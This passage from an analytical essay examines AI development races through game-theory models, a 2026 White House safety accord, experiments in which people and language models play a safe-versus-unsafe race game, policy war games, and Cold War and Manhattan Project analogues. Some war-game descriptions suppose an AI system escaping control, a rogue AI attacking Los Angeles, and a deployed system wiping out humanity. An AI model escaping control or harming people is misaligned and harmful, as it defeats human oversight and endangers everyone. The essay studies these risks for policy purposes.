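In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts its capability research to 0.06 percent of its computing power, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about a quarter of the reduction that would follow if all three made the same cut. A promise by all three wouldn't last without enforcement, because each could gain by speeding up again.

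When one of N labs shows a little restraint, its rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the business that a lab keeps whether it wins or loses. This condition always holds with two labs. With four, the prize must be worth more than eight times that business, or the rivals speed up. Restraint by one lab is therefore more likely to spread when it has few rivals.

UChicago Harris reports a more hopeful result from the fixed-pool model, in which competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to doing so. Such a commitment can also help in Gan's model, but most of the danger remains even if one lab nearly halts.

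### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment. Each company would also have an internal team to make sure its controls work, an independent auditor to assess them, and a committee of independent board members to oversee the results.

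Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the agreement is voluntary, and it has no penalties. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The Accord had no deadlines at first. In December, the companies agreed to form their safety teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

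In Gan's model, the Accord doesn't slow the race, because it limits neither a lab's speed nor what the lab gains from speed. It could still lower the risk if audits led labs to do more safety research. If every lab used 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The labs would offset part of the benefit by moving all their remaining computing power into capability research. With the same share for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

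Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), adds that the Accord doesn't reserve any computing power for safety research or specify whether it should come from customer use or capability research. Labs also don't yet keep the accounts that an auditor would need to check such a commitment.

The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from Gan's assumptions that labs choose only their speed and that the Accord doesn't change their reasons for choosing it. In practice, an audit could slow a lab down if it delayed a release to fix what the auditor found. The signatories have also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to discuss a common pace, although Gan cites a law firm's warning that even joint standards may raise antitrust concerns.

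### From firms to states

Both 2026 models are about firms competing for a commercial prize, but the problem of uncounted harm applies almost unchanged to states. Two racing states would each overlook the harm to the other and to all countries outside the race.

The contest could be stronger between states. In Gan's model, a lab that loses still has a valuable business, whereas a state that lost a military race might lose its independence. If losers kept nothing, π would rise to 1, and the hurdle for two racers would rise from 5.0 to 8.0 percent a month. Two states in that position would race almost as hard as Gan's three labs, though they would race much less if they expected to remain secure in second place.

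Resources also work differently for states than for firms. A fixed pool is a reasonable assumption for firms that compete for the same engineers and chips. But a government can raise taxes and build power stations, so a new state in the race is likely to add resources, as a new lab does in Gan's model. The finding that firms race towards an expected loss applies more easily to states, because a state that can't stop its rivals faces much of the danger whether it races or not. It may, however, have options that firms lack, such as sabotage or threats.

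The remedies are harder to apply to states, because no authority can merge them or impose a common rule on them as a government can with firms. The nearest equivalent to a merger would be for allies to pool their programmes.

Gan also finds that if all labs immediately published every capability discovery, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would face all the extra hazard from its own research. Military rivals are unlikely to agree to this, since they would have to give up the lead they are competing for.

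### Relative gains among many states

*Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* seems to support the opposite view, since Snidal found that relative gains impede cooperation much less among several states than between two.

For example, suppose a state's security is its own capability minus the average capability of the other states. A deal would give the state 3 units of capability and its partner 7. If they are the only two states, the deal changes the state's security by 3 − 7 = −4, so the state refuses. If there are five states, the partner's gain raises the average of the other four by only 1.75, so the deal changes the state's security by 3 − 1.75 = 1.25 and the state accepts.

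Realists objected to this kind of argument. In an exchange published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist case. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, argued that the result depended on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. The example gives every other state equal weight, which is doubtful. A state that fears one powerful neighbour won't necessarily fear it less because there are three weak states further away. Snidal also accepts that relative gains may still shape cooperation when a few states dominate the system.

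Even if Snidal is right, adding racers can still add risk, because his argument concerns only how much a state minds when others gain. The labs in Gan's model mind others' gains only because just one lab can win the prize, and they still race harder as their number grows. A new state could make two old rivals less concerned about each other's gains while also becoming another contender for first place and another possible source of disaster.

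A deal that strengthens two of five states improves their position against the other three, but a pact between the two to hold back worsens it. Suppose two states each give up 3 units of capability for safety. If they are the only two, their losses cancel and neither becomes less secure. If three others carry on as before, each of the two loses 2.25 units of security. They would lose no security if all five held back, but all five would then have to sign the pact and accept inspections.

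## Experiments with people, language models and war games

In the models so far, players work out their best choice. Real players may copy whatever seems to succeed, or treat a rival as the rival has treated them. Researchers have studied such behaviour in a simple race game played by people and by language models, and in role-playing exercises about AI crises.

### How unsafe play spreads by imitation

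*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 players who meet in pairs and race. Each round, a player takes a safe or an unsafe step. A safe step lowers the player's payoff by 1, while an unsafe step has no such penalty and is s times as fast. The pair also share a benefit of 4 each round, with more going to the faster player, and the first to finish wins a large prize.

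Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional players start safe and then copy their rival's last move. A player that is always unsafe has a probability p of a setback that destroys its earnings, and one that is unsafe half the time has half that risk. Players tend to imitate those that earn more, and occasionally try a random strategy.

In a short race, the prize matters far more than the rounds. Two safe players split it, and so do two unsafe players, but the unsafe pair finish s times as fast and each keeps its earnings with probability 1 − p. If earnings count per round, the pair do better by being safe when:

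p > 1 − 1/s

But an unsafe player beats a safe one outright. Against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, a safe player averages a quarter of the prize. An unsafe player averages three-quarters, multiplied by s(1 − p). Safe play therefore spreads only when:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If unsafe steps are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Between them, everyone would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play spreads. Above 78 percent, safe play spreads without regulation. Below 33 percent, the racers earn more by being unsafe, so Han and colleagues conclude that safety rules could do harm. That conclusion would not hold if the setbacks also hurt people outside the race.

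Reciprocity can solve the problem in a long race but not in a short one. In a short race, conditional players do no better than safe ones, because their first safe step puts them behind an unsafe rival and copying the rival never closes the gap. In a long race, the prize is small compared with the earnings from all the rounds, so one lost step hardly matters. With these payoffs and no inspections, mutual safety is better for both players when the risk p is above 50 percent. Conditional play also spreads from 50 percent, whereas always playing safe spreads only from 64 percent.

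Han and colleagues also let inspectors catch unsafe players, who then lose that round's earnings. This deters unsafe play in a long race but has little effect in a short one, where the prize is much larger than a single round's earnings. Frequent inspections favour players who are always safe over conditional players, who get caught when they copy an unsafe rival.

Unsafe play is harder to stop when there are more competitors. If the short-race comparison is extended to five players, assuming every number of unsafe rivals is equally likely, the upper threshold rises from 78 to 94 percent and the lower one stays at 33 percent.

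If both players are unsafe but one is faster, the faster one takes the whole prize, so the slower one can't win a share by being unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han cite work by Cimpeanu and colleagues as evidence that differences between players can change how common unsafe play becomes.

### What people did in a two-player race

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the model into an online experiment, published in July 2026. Their main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs, each playing a company in a technology race. A safe choice moved a player 1 step forward and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. Each round, players earned 1 unit each if both chose the safe option and 2 each if both chose the unsafe one. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6.

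The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. The winner, or each tied player, then risked losing everything earned in the race. The chance of losing it was the player's share of unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the treatment.

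From the second round on, people chose the unsafe option 64.0 percent of the time when the maximum risk was 10 percent, 55.8 percent when it was 60 percent, and 56.4 percent when it was 90 percent. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted in advance that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60 percent, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among gambles, would affect how they played, but the data supported neither prediction.

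The researchers added the 10 percent treatment after the first results had surprised them. Unsafe play was significantly more common in this treatment than in the other two. But 69 percent of its players were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent treatment, and the difference in unsafe play was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for nationality and other characteristics.

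The rules of the game may explain why a high maximum risk deterred people so little. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds, the expected length, and one player is always safe. If the other is always safe too, each earns 59 units. If the other makes a single unsafe choice, that player wins outright with 110.4 units. Even in the 90 percent treatment, the chance of losing those units would be only 10 percent, so the expected payoff is about 99. However, most people made unsafe choices much more often than that. A winner who was unsafe 56 percent of the time in the 90 percent treatment had about an even chance of losing everything.

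### Did people take risks because they were behind?

The rival's previous move had the clearest influence on a player's choice. A player who had an even chance of choosing unsafe after a round in which both players chose safe would have had an estimated chance of about 65 percent if the rival had chosen unsafe instead. People who chose unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later.

The evidence about race position is weaker, despite the article's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. After a round in which both players chose safely, being one step behind instead of level raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34 percent. That estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it isn't significant when the analysis leaves out first-round choices (p = 0.113).

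After a player's own unsafe move, the estimate changes sign, so players who were ahead were more likely to be unsafe again. These analyses were also exploratory, and the researchers warn against reading them as causal. Habitually unsafe people tend to end up in front, which could mask a real effect of being behind.

Even a reliable effect would not confirm Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's theory that a state facing defeat will gamble on a dangerous technology. In the experiment, the loser faced no setback and kept its earnings from the rounds. A player who was sure to lose gained 1.4 units from each unsafe choice and risked nothing, so the payoffs alone were reason enough to play recklessly.

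### Language models in the same race

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, compared these people with language models playing the same game. Each model played against a copy of itself. The rules were unchanged, so only winners and tied players faced the accumulated risk. The table gives the share of unsafe choices for five of the models, with ten races at each risk level, next to the results for people:

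| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The three Gemini models became safer as the risk rose, while the two GPT models hardly responded to it. Pham and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5, which was almost always unsafe when the risk was 10 percent and almost never unsafe when it was 90 percent. Its unsafe rate averaged 33 percent over the first five rounds, which implies that it was nearly always safe at 60 percent risk too.

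Opus 5 came closest to the sharp switch that the theory predicts. If players readily imitate success, a version of the Han model adapted to this game predicts unsafe rates of 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels. Fernández Domingos and Han could match people's behavior only by assuming that players imitate success weakly and often switch strategy at random.

People also varied far more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while 95 percent of GPT-5 nano's games fell into three. A model can therefore match the human average without reproducing the range of human behaviour.

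Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using only the two GPT models. The unsafe rates were:

| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Neither model became steadily more or less safe as the number of players grew. These results can't settle whether more competitors make a race more dangerous, because adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions.

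In these larger races, GPT-5 nano made unsafe choices 33 percent of the time when it was in last place and 20 percent when it was in the lead. When its instructions described a company executive with a strong taste for risk, the order reversed, to 50 percent in last place and 63 percent in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is because players who make unsafe choices are more likely to end up in the lead.

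The instructions generally had a very large effect. In the two-player race, changing the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-loving raised the unsafe rate by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference.

A language model may also make plausible moves without keeping track of the game. When Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, its answers about the rules were correct 97 percent of the time, but its answers about the next state of the race were correct only 22 percent of the time. Larger models may do better, but a model's unsafe choice is weak evidence of strategy unless researchers have checked that the model can keep track of the race.

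### When only the winner bears the risk

Neither the experiment with people nor the comparison with language models included a disaster that harms every player. This omission matters most when a careful player faces a reckless one.

Suppose the rival is always unsafe, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the race lasts nine rounds. A player who stays safe loses the race but keeps 5.4 units for certain. A player who is also always unsafe ties and earns 68 units, but has only a 10 percent chance of keeping them, so the expected payoff is 6.8 units. The two choices are almost equally good.

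Now suppose a single setback would wipe out both players' earnings. Staying safe is then worth only 0.54 units, because the rival's recklessness endangers the careful player too. Matching the rival is still worth 6.8 units. The risk of a shared disaster can therefore make people more willing to join a race that has already started, as in Tan's model.

It could also make them more careful. If any player's unsafe choices could trigger the disaster, a player in last place could no longer be reckless without consequences. An experiment would have to vary who suffers the setback to find out which effect is stronger.

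Han and colleagues report that their short-race results also hold when the racers share the setbacks. But the loser of a short race earns almost nothing, so it has little to lose from its rival's setback. A state that came second in an AI race would still have its population and territory to lose.

### Intelligence Rising

War games can include governments, espionage and an AI system that escapes control. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, held between 2020 and 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two representing the United States and China and two representing technology companies.

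Each turn, the teams chose political actions and divided their research effort between projects, including safety work. They could keep these choices secret. A facilitator decided what happened next, often by rolling dice. A dice roll also helped determine whether the most advanced AI was safe.

No team delayed deploying the AI because of safety concerns, although the facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Companies often urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from deploying first. Players in a few games agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one party cheated.

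TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a war game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, which raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. No team spent anything on safety research, even in the turn when human-level AI came within reach. One team eventually deployed a system without knowing whether it was safe, and the system wiped out humanity.

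The 43 games are weaker evidence than the same result from 43 real governments would be, because they are not independent trials of a real decision. As TIME points out, the designers believe that very powerful AI will arrive soon and is likely to be dangerous, and they built both beliefs into the rules. The three facilitators who supplied the findings had also helped design the game, and they compared notes between sessions. They had filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

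Players may also behave differently because the game is about to end. A team that waits on the last turn gives up its chance of winning and has no later turn in which to benefit from its caution. A real government would have to live with the consequences of either choice.

The games are better evidence of how people reason under these pressures. They show, for example, that players who know about the dangers of AI can still decide to deploy it. At least 39 of the 43 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to do so.

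### RAND's Day After exercises

The Day After exercises at RAND focus more on discussion. Usually, 10 to 16 people spend two hours playing senior American officials who advise the president on an AI crisis that unfolds in two stages. The organisers write the rival's moves in advance rather than having a team play the rival, so the exercises can't show how restraint by one side would affect the other.

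Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarise six runs of a race scenario in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Players first learn that China has launched a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then says it has already built AGI and asks for government support.

Players who expected AGI to bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or hinder China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

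The same considerations determine the choice in Abraham and colleagues' RAND game, where a country accelerates alone only if the expected gain from speed exceeds the harm it causes. The exercises suggest that people who hear the same briefing can disagree about the size of the gain and the harm, and therefore about which game they are playing.

In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that killed 26 people in Los Angeles. They said that an attack by China would be an act of war and would call for a forceful response, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to contain it. They thought they couldn't do both, so wrongly blaming China could have turned a shared disaster into a conflict between states.

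RAND does not present these exercises as forecasts. On the blog of RAND's centre on AGI, Girven describes 52 runs of nine scenarios and writes that the goal is "not prediction but preparedness". Smith and colleagues leave the search for trends across many runs to later work. How often players chose to race would also be weak evidence of how governments would act, because the organisers choose both the crisis and the players.

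### Officials and real stakes

The experiment with people recruited its players from an online platform, so it offers no direct evidence about officials. Current and former officials did take part in the Robot Insurgency war games. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs of another war game, whose 119 participants included senior officials, but that scenario concerned an AI-made virus, not a race.

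The most relevant exercises may be secret. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told TIME that officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room to play out American and Chinese moves in an AI race. The details are classified, and he would not say how the exercises ended.

Nobody in any of these studies was risking their country's survival. Higher stakes would not necessarily make people more careful, because they would make both defeat and disaster worse. In the Armstrong model, enmity depends on how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. Officials would take more risks than they do in a game if real stakes made defeat seem much worse and disaster only slightly worse, and fewer risks if the opposite were true.

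## The atomic bomb and the missile gap: risks taken on beliefs about a rival

In the technology races of the Second World War and the Cold War, governments often had little idea how far their rivals had got. The United States raced Germany to the atomic bomb, although Germany had no programme to build one. In the late 1950s, it raced to close a nonexistent Soviet lead in long-range missiles. In the race models, learning about a rival can raise or lower the risk a player takes, but the information is always true.

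### Why the Allies feared a German bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938, and Germany still had some of the world's best nuclear physicists. According to HistoryNet, Germany had begun uranium research two years before the United States. When the Allies attacked a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use, Germany quickly repaired it. The Nuclear Museum's *Alsos Mission* (2014) reports that many people thought Germany might be two years ahead. Without evidence to the contrary, they assumed that its best scientists were working on a bomb with the support of all of German industry.

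A German bomb could have won Hitler the war, so not coming second seemed worth almost any expense. The United States formally set up the Manhattan Project in August 1942, and by August 1945 it had employed some 485,000 people. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, worried that Germany might speed up its own work by using forced labour and ignoring safety, according to Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*

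Emery-Xu and colleagues think growing certainty about the technology also intensified the race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when bombs would be ready, and spending rose sharply. Their model treats this growing certainty as a rise in decisiveness. But the United States had also entered the war in December 1941, which was reason enough to spend more.

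### Could a test ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, met a small group of physicists in Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, wanted to use the heat of an atomic bomb to make hydrogen nuclei fuse, which would release far more energy. He also asked whether the same heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each reaction heated enough air to start others, fusion could spread through the atmosphere around the world.

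Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, but it was probably a year earlier, since *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) puts the Berkeley meeting in July 1942. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, calculated that the reaction was extremely unlikely. Bethe recalled that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed, in a 1991 interview included in Horgan (2023), *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. Emil Konopinski later did more thorough calculations.

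The best-known analysis is a 1946 report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They compared the energy that fusion would release in hot air with the energy the air would lose. Hot electrons radiate energy, and most of it escapes because air is transparent. Even when the three physicists assumed that nitrogen reacted very readily, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature.

The ratio of losses to gains fell as low as about 1.6, which they found disquieting. But the historian Alex Wellerstein points out, in a comment Horgan published, that it would fall that low only at tens of billions of degrees, far hotter than any bomb they were considering could make the air. According to the report's summary, quoted in part by Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, even a bomb of more than 1,000 cubic metres would not start a chain reaction. In such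 a large volume of hot air, electrons would also lose energy by colliding with light, an effect Compton had discovered.

This report came a year after the first test, Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. Before the test, the physicists had to rely on Bethe's work and Konopinski's earlier calculations. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at Trinity than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because they had had to extrapolate further from known facts for Trinity. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, considers the 1946 analysis fairly definitive, but notes that it ends by calling for more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

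Accounts differ on how worried the physicists were. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that Teller privately urged the government to delay, but neither Bethe nor Wellerstein mentions this. Bethe called the idea that the bomb could ignite the atmosphere nonsense, though Wellerstein suspects that Bethe was tired of the subject by 1991 and played down the earlier concern. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) recounts that Fermi jokingly took bets just before the test on whether it would destroy the world. James Conant, a senior science administrator, wrote that the flash lasted so long that he briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

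Atmospheric ignition is therefore a poor example of racers neglecting safety. The physicists spotted the danger three years before the test, investigated it and reached the right answer. But they had no independent review, because the people who judged the danger were also building the bomb, and secrecy prevented almost everyone else from checking their work. According to Bethe, even Compton never saw the calculations.

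### The risk Compton would accept

In 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton. By her account, he had decided not to go ahead if the chance of destroying the world was greater than three in a million, and the calculations had put it slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million. Kent can't see how any calculation could have produced such a number, since the 1946 report contains no probabilities. In 2000, Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary, and Bethe thought that Compton had made it up and that it was far too high.

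Compton may not have said it. Nautilus points out that many of the interview's quotations repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Kent thinks Compton probably did say it, because he never corrected an account that made him look reckless.

A three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone is not negligible. With a world population of about 2.3 billion, it amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations.

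The limit is extremely strict by the standards of the race models, though. Suppose a delay would have removed the risk of ignition but given Germany a 10 percent chance of being first. A player with an enmity of 0.8 would accept a risk of up to 8 percent to avoid the delay. A limit of three in a million corresponds to an enmity of 0.00003. Compton also reportedly told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending humanity, the opposite of "Better dead than Red". If the account is accurate, he feared a rival enough to build the bomb but still considered extinction far worse than defeat.

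### What the Allies learned about Germany

The German army withdrew from uranium research in early 1942 to concentrate on weapons it could use soon. A civilian council continued the work on a small scale. Popp and colleagues cite an estimate that the whole wartime programme had a budget of 10 million marks, compared with 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They conclude that Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had started a large programme by about mid-1940.

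Mark Walker, the leading historian of the German nuclear programme, thinks its scientists worked as hard as they could with the resources they had. Popp and colleagues disagree, arguing that the scientists never even figured out how a bomb would work. But both agree that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

Signs of this reached Britain early. German physicists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, many on subjects that people rushing to build a bomb would have had no time for. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in the British programme, studied the German journals for the first few years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), three German physicists also told the Norwegian resistance in the summer of 1942 that Germany was not building a bomb.

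Germany could have planted this evidence, so none of it was proof. In March 1944, Oppenheimer wrote to a security officer about a German paper that seemed to show ignorance of a point crucial to the bomb, and warned that the ignorance might be feigned. The Americans also missed easy opportunities to learn more. According to Popp and colleagues, the Americans probably never studied the German journals systematically. Soviet scientists, by contrast, concluded from a book by Werner Heisenberg on cosmic rays that Germany was not working on a bomb.

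The Manhattan Project's secrecy made the problem worse, because it left ordinary military intelligence officers knowing nothing about atomic energy and unable to judge what Germany was doing. The army therefore set up a separate mission, Alsos, in late 1943. It followed the Allied armies through Italy and France, and in November 1944 it found German nuclear scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, its scientific head, concluded that month that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one soon.

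Groves wanted stronger evidence. Germany had seized about 1,200 tons of uranium ore in Belgium in 1940, and he thought that as long as it was missing, Germany might be preparing to use atomic weapons. Alsos did not find most of the ore until April 1945, when Groves wrote that the discovery seemed to rule out a German bomb.

The Allies' fear was wrong but understandable in 1942, when they had to weigh a small chance of a terrible outcome against reports that might be false. By the end of 1944, the case for urgency was much weaker.

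### Why the work went on

Germany surrendered more than two months before Trinity. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos around the end of 1944, once he learned that Germany had given up on a bomb, but few others did the same. Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter had alerted President Roosevelt to the possibility of a bomb, told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. (Emery-Xu and colleagues place this remark in a letter to Roosevelt, who died in 1945.)

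Popp and colleagues say momentum led to the decision to continue. By 1944 the project had become too large and expensive to stop, and the war against Japan was still going on. Wellerstein, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, says the bomb's purpose gradually changed from the deterrent against Germany that scientists had wanted to a weapon for use against Japan.

The test then had a new deadline, because President Truman needed to know whether the bomb worked before he began talks with Stalin at Potsdam. Groves kept to the date even though meteorologists had forecast thunderstorms, which could have brought fallout down on nearby towns. The team waited about an hour and a half for the weather to improve, but nobody warned or evacuated local residents. This was a more practical sacrifice of safety than accepting any risk of igniting the atmosphere, and it was not motivated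 by fear of a German bomb.

The project also helped create its next rival, the Soviet programme. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had reviewed German papers with Peierls and found little cause for alarm, passed secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union. *The atomic bomb* (2026) reports that Stalin ordered a rapid expansion of the Soviet programme after Potsdam.

### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead from one superpower's territory to the other's. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", although they were producing hardly any.

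American estimates of the Soviet force, from Emery-Xu and colleagues and from declassified intelligence reports, fell steeply once better evidence arrived:

| Estimate or count | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| US Air Force forecast, 1957 | Hundreds as early as 1959 |
| National intelligence estimate, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| National intelligence estimate, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Actual number, 1961 | 4 |

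Even the September estimate of Soviet ICBMs was too high. The United States had about 40 ICBMs by then, ten times as many as the Soviet Union.

The armed services disagreed about the evidence. The Air Force, which would own most of the new American missiles, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few. Their estimates matched their interests, since they were competing for money. John F. Kennedy also made the supposed gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

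The fear was that a Soviet surprise attack could destroy American bombers on the ground, leaving too few to retaliate. Four missiles were too few to do that, though hundreds might have been enough. Memories of the earlier race added to the alarm. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear planning at RAND, wrote in a memoir passage quoted by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) that key experts believed they were "again in a desperate race" with a totalitarian enemy.

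### A build-up that outlasted the mistake

By September 1961, satellite photographs had largely disproved the missile gap, but the American build-up was only beginning. The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961 and more than 1,000 by 1965. Some of these missiles were already on order, and planners also wanted weapons that could survive an attack better than bombers could. But the government could have cut its plans, and the false estimate of Soviet missiles can't explain why it kept expanding the force after 1961.

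Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the United States raced because it had only private information and believed it was behind. They suggest that it might have held back if Soviet leaders had backed up their claims. That is doubtful, because Sputnik publicly demonstrated Soviet ability, and Emery-Xu and colleagues themselves say it made President Eisenhower speed up the American satellite programme. The Soviet Union also didn't have hundreds of missiles to show the world.

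The safety that the United States gave up is harder to identify. Emery-Xu and colleagues call its strategy risky but do not identify any precaution it skipped in building the missiles. The main danger was an accidental war. Stafford and colleagues note that American and Soviet early-warning systems falsely reported nuclear attacks many times, and a missile, unlike a bomber, can't turn back after launch. Having more missiles on alert therefore created more ways for a false alarm to end in disaster. But the United States would probably have kept some forces on alert even if it had not believed in a missile gap, because it also feared Soviet bombers and an invasion of Europe.

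In October 1961, American officials announced that the United States was far ahead. A year later, Khrushchev was secretly placing shorter-range missiles in Cuba, and many historians think Soviet weakness in ICBMs was one of the reasons. If they are right, he behaved like the frustrated laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model, and better American intelligence didn't immediately make the contest safer.

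### Soviet biological weapons and Sverdlovsk

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them. The treaty had no inspection system. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme.

Many Soviet officials wrongly believed that the Americans had also continued in secret. American spies had earlier fed them false information about US weapons research. This deception, which Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme, may have encouraged the belief. In the race models, a player that sees its rival stop has a reason to stop too. Here the United States stopped and said so, but the Soviet Union had no way to check and did not believe it.

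In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. (Emery-Xu and colleagues misdate the accident to 1982 and put the death toll at over 100.) Matthew Meselson and colleagues, who investigated in Sverdlovsk in the 1990s, counted at least 66 deaths and found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the plant. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and it was 1992 before Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

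According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said they had put performance ahead of safety because they feared the United States would catch up. But it is unclear whether that fear caused this accident. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the programme, later heard that workers had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. That sounds more like ordinary carelessness than a decision to accept risk for speed.

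The accident also wasn't a shared disaster, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person and the deaths were all on the Soviet side. An escaped virus that spread easily could have harmed every country, and the secrecy around the programme would have kept foreign governments from quickly learning what they were facing.

### How far a few cases can go

Historians remember these episodes partly because the mistakes were so striking, so we can't use them to estimate how often governments misjudge their rivals. Some races started from accurate beliefs. The United States and the Soviet Union each correctly believed the other was working on a hydrogen bomb, and they tested thermonuclear devices in 1952 and 1953 respectively. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns against mistaken sprints for new weapons but accepts that not every sprint is a mistake.

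Governments also underestimate their rivals. In early 1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have an atomic bomb by mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. Before Sputnik, Eisenhower gave the American satellite programme a low priority because his government underestimated Soviet progress. A state that makes this mistake may be careful at first and then rush when it learns the truth.

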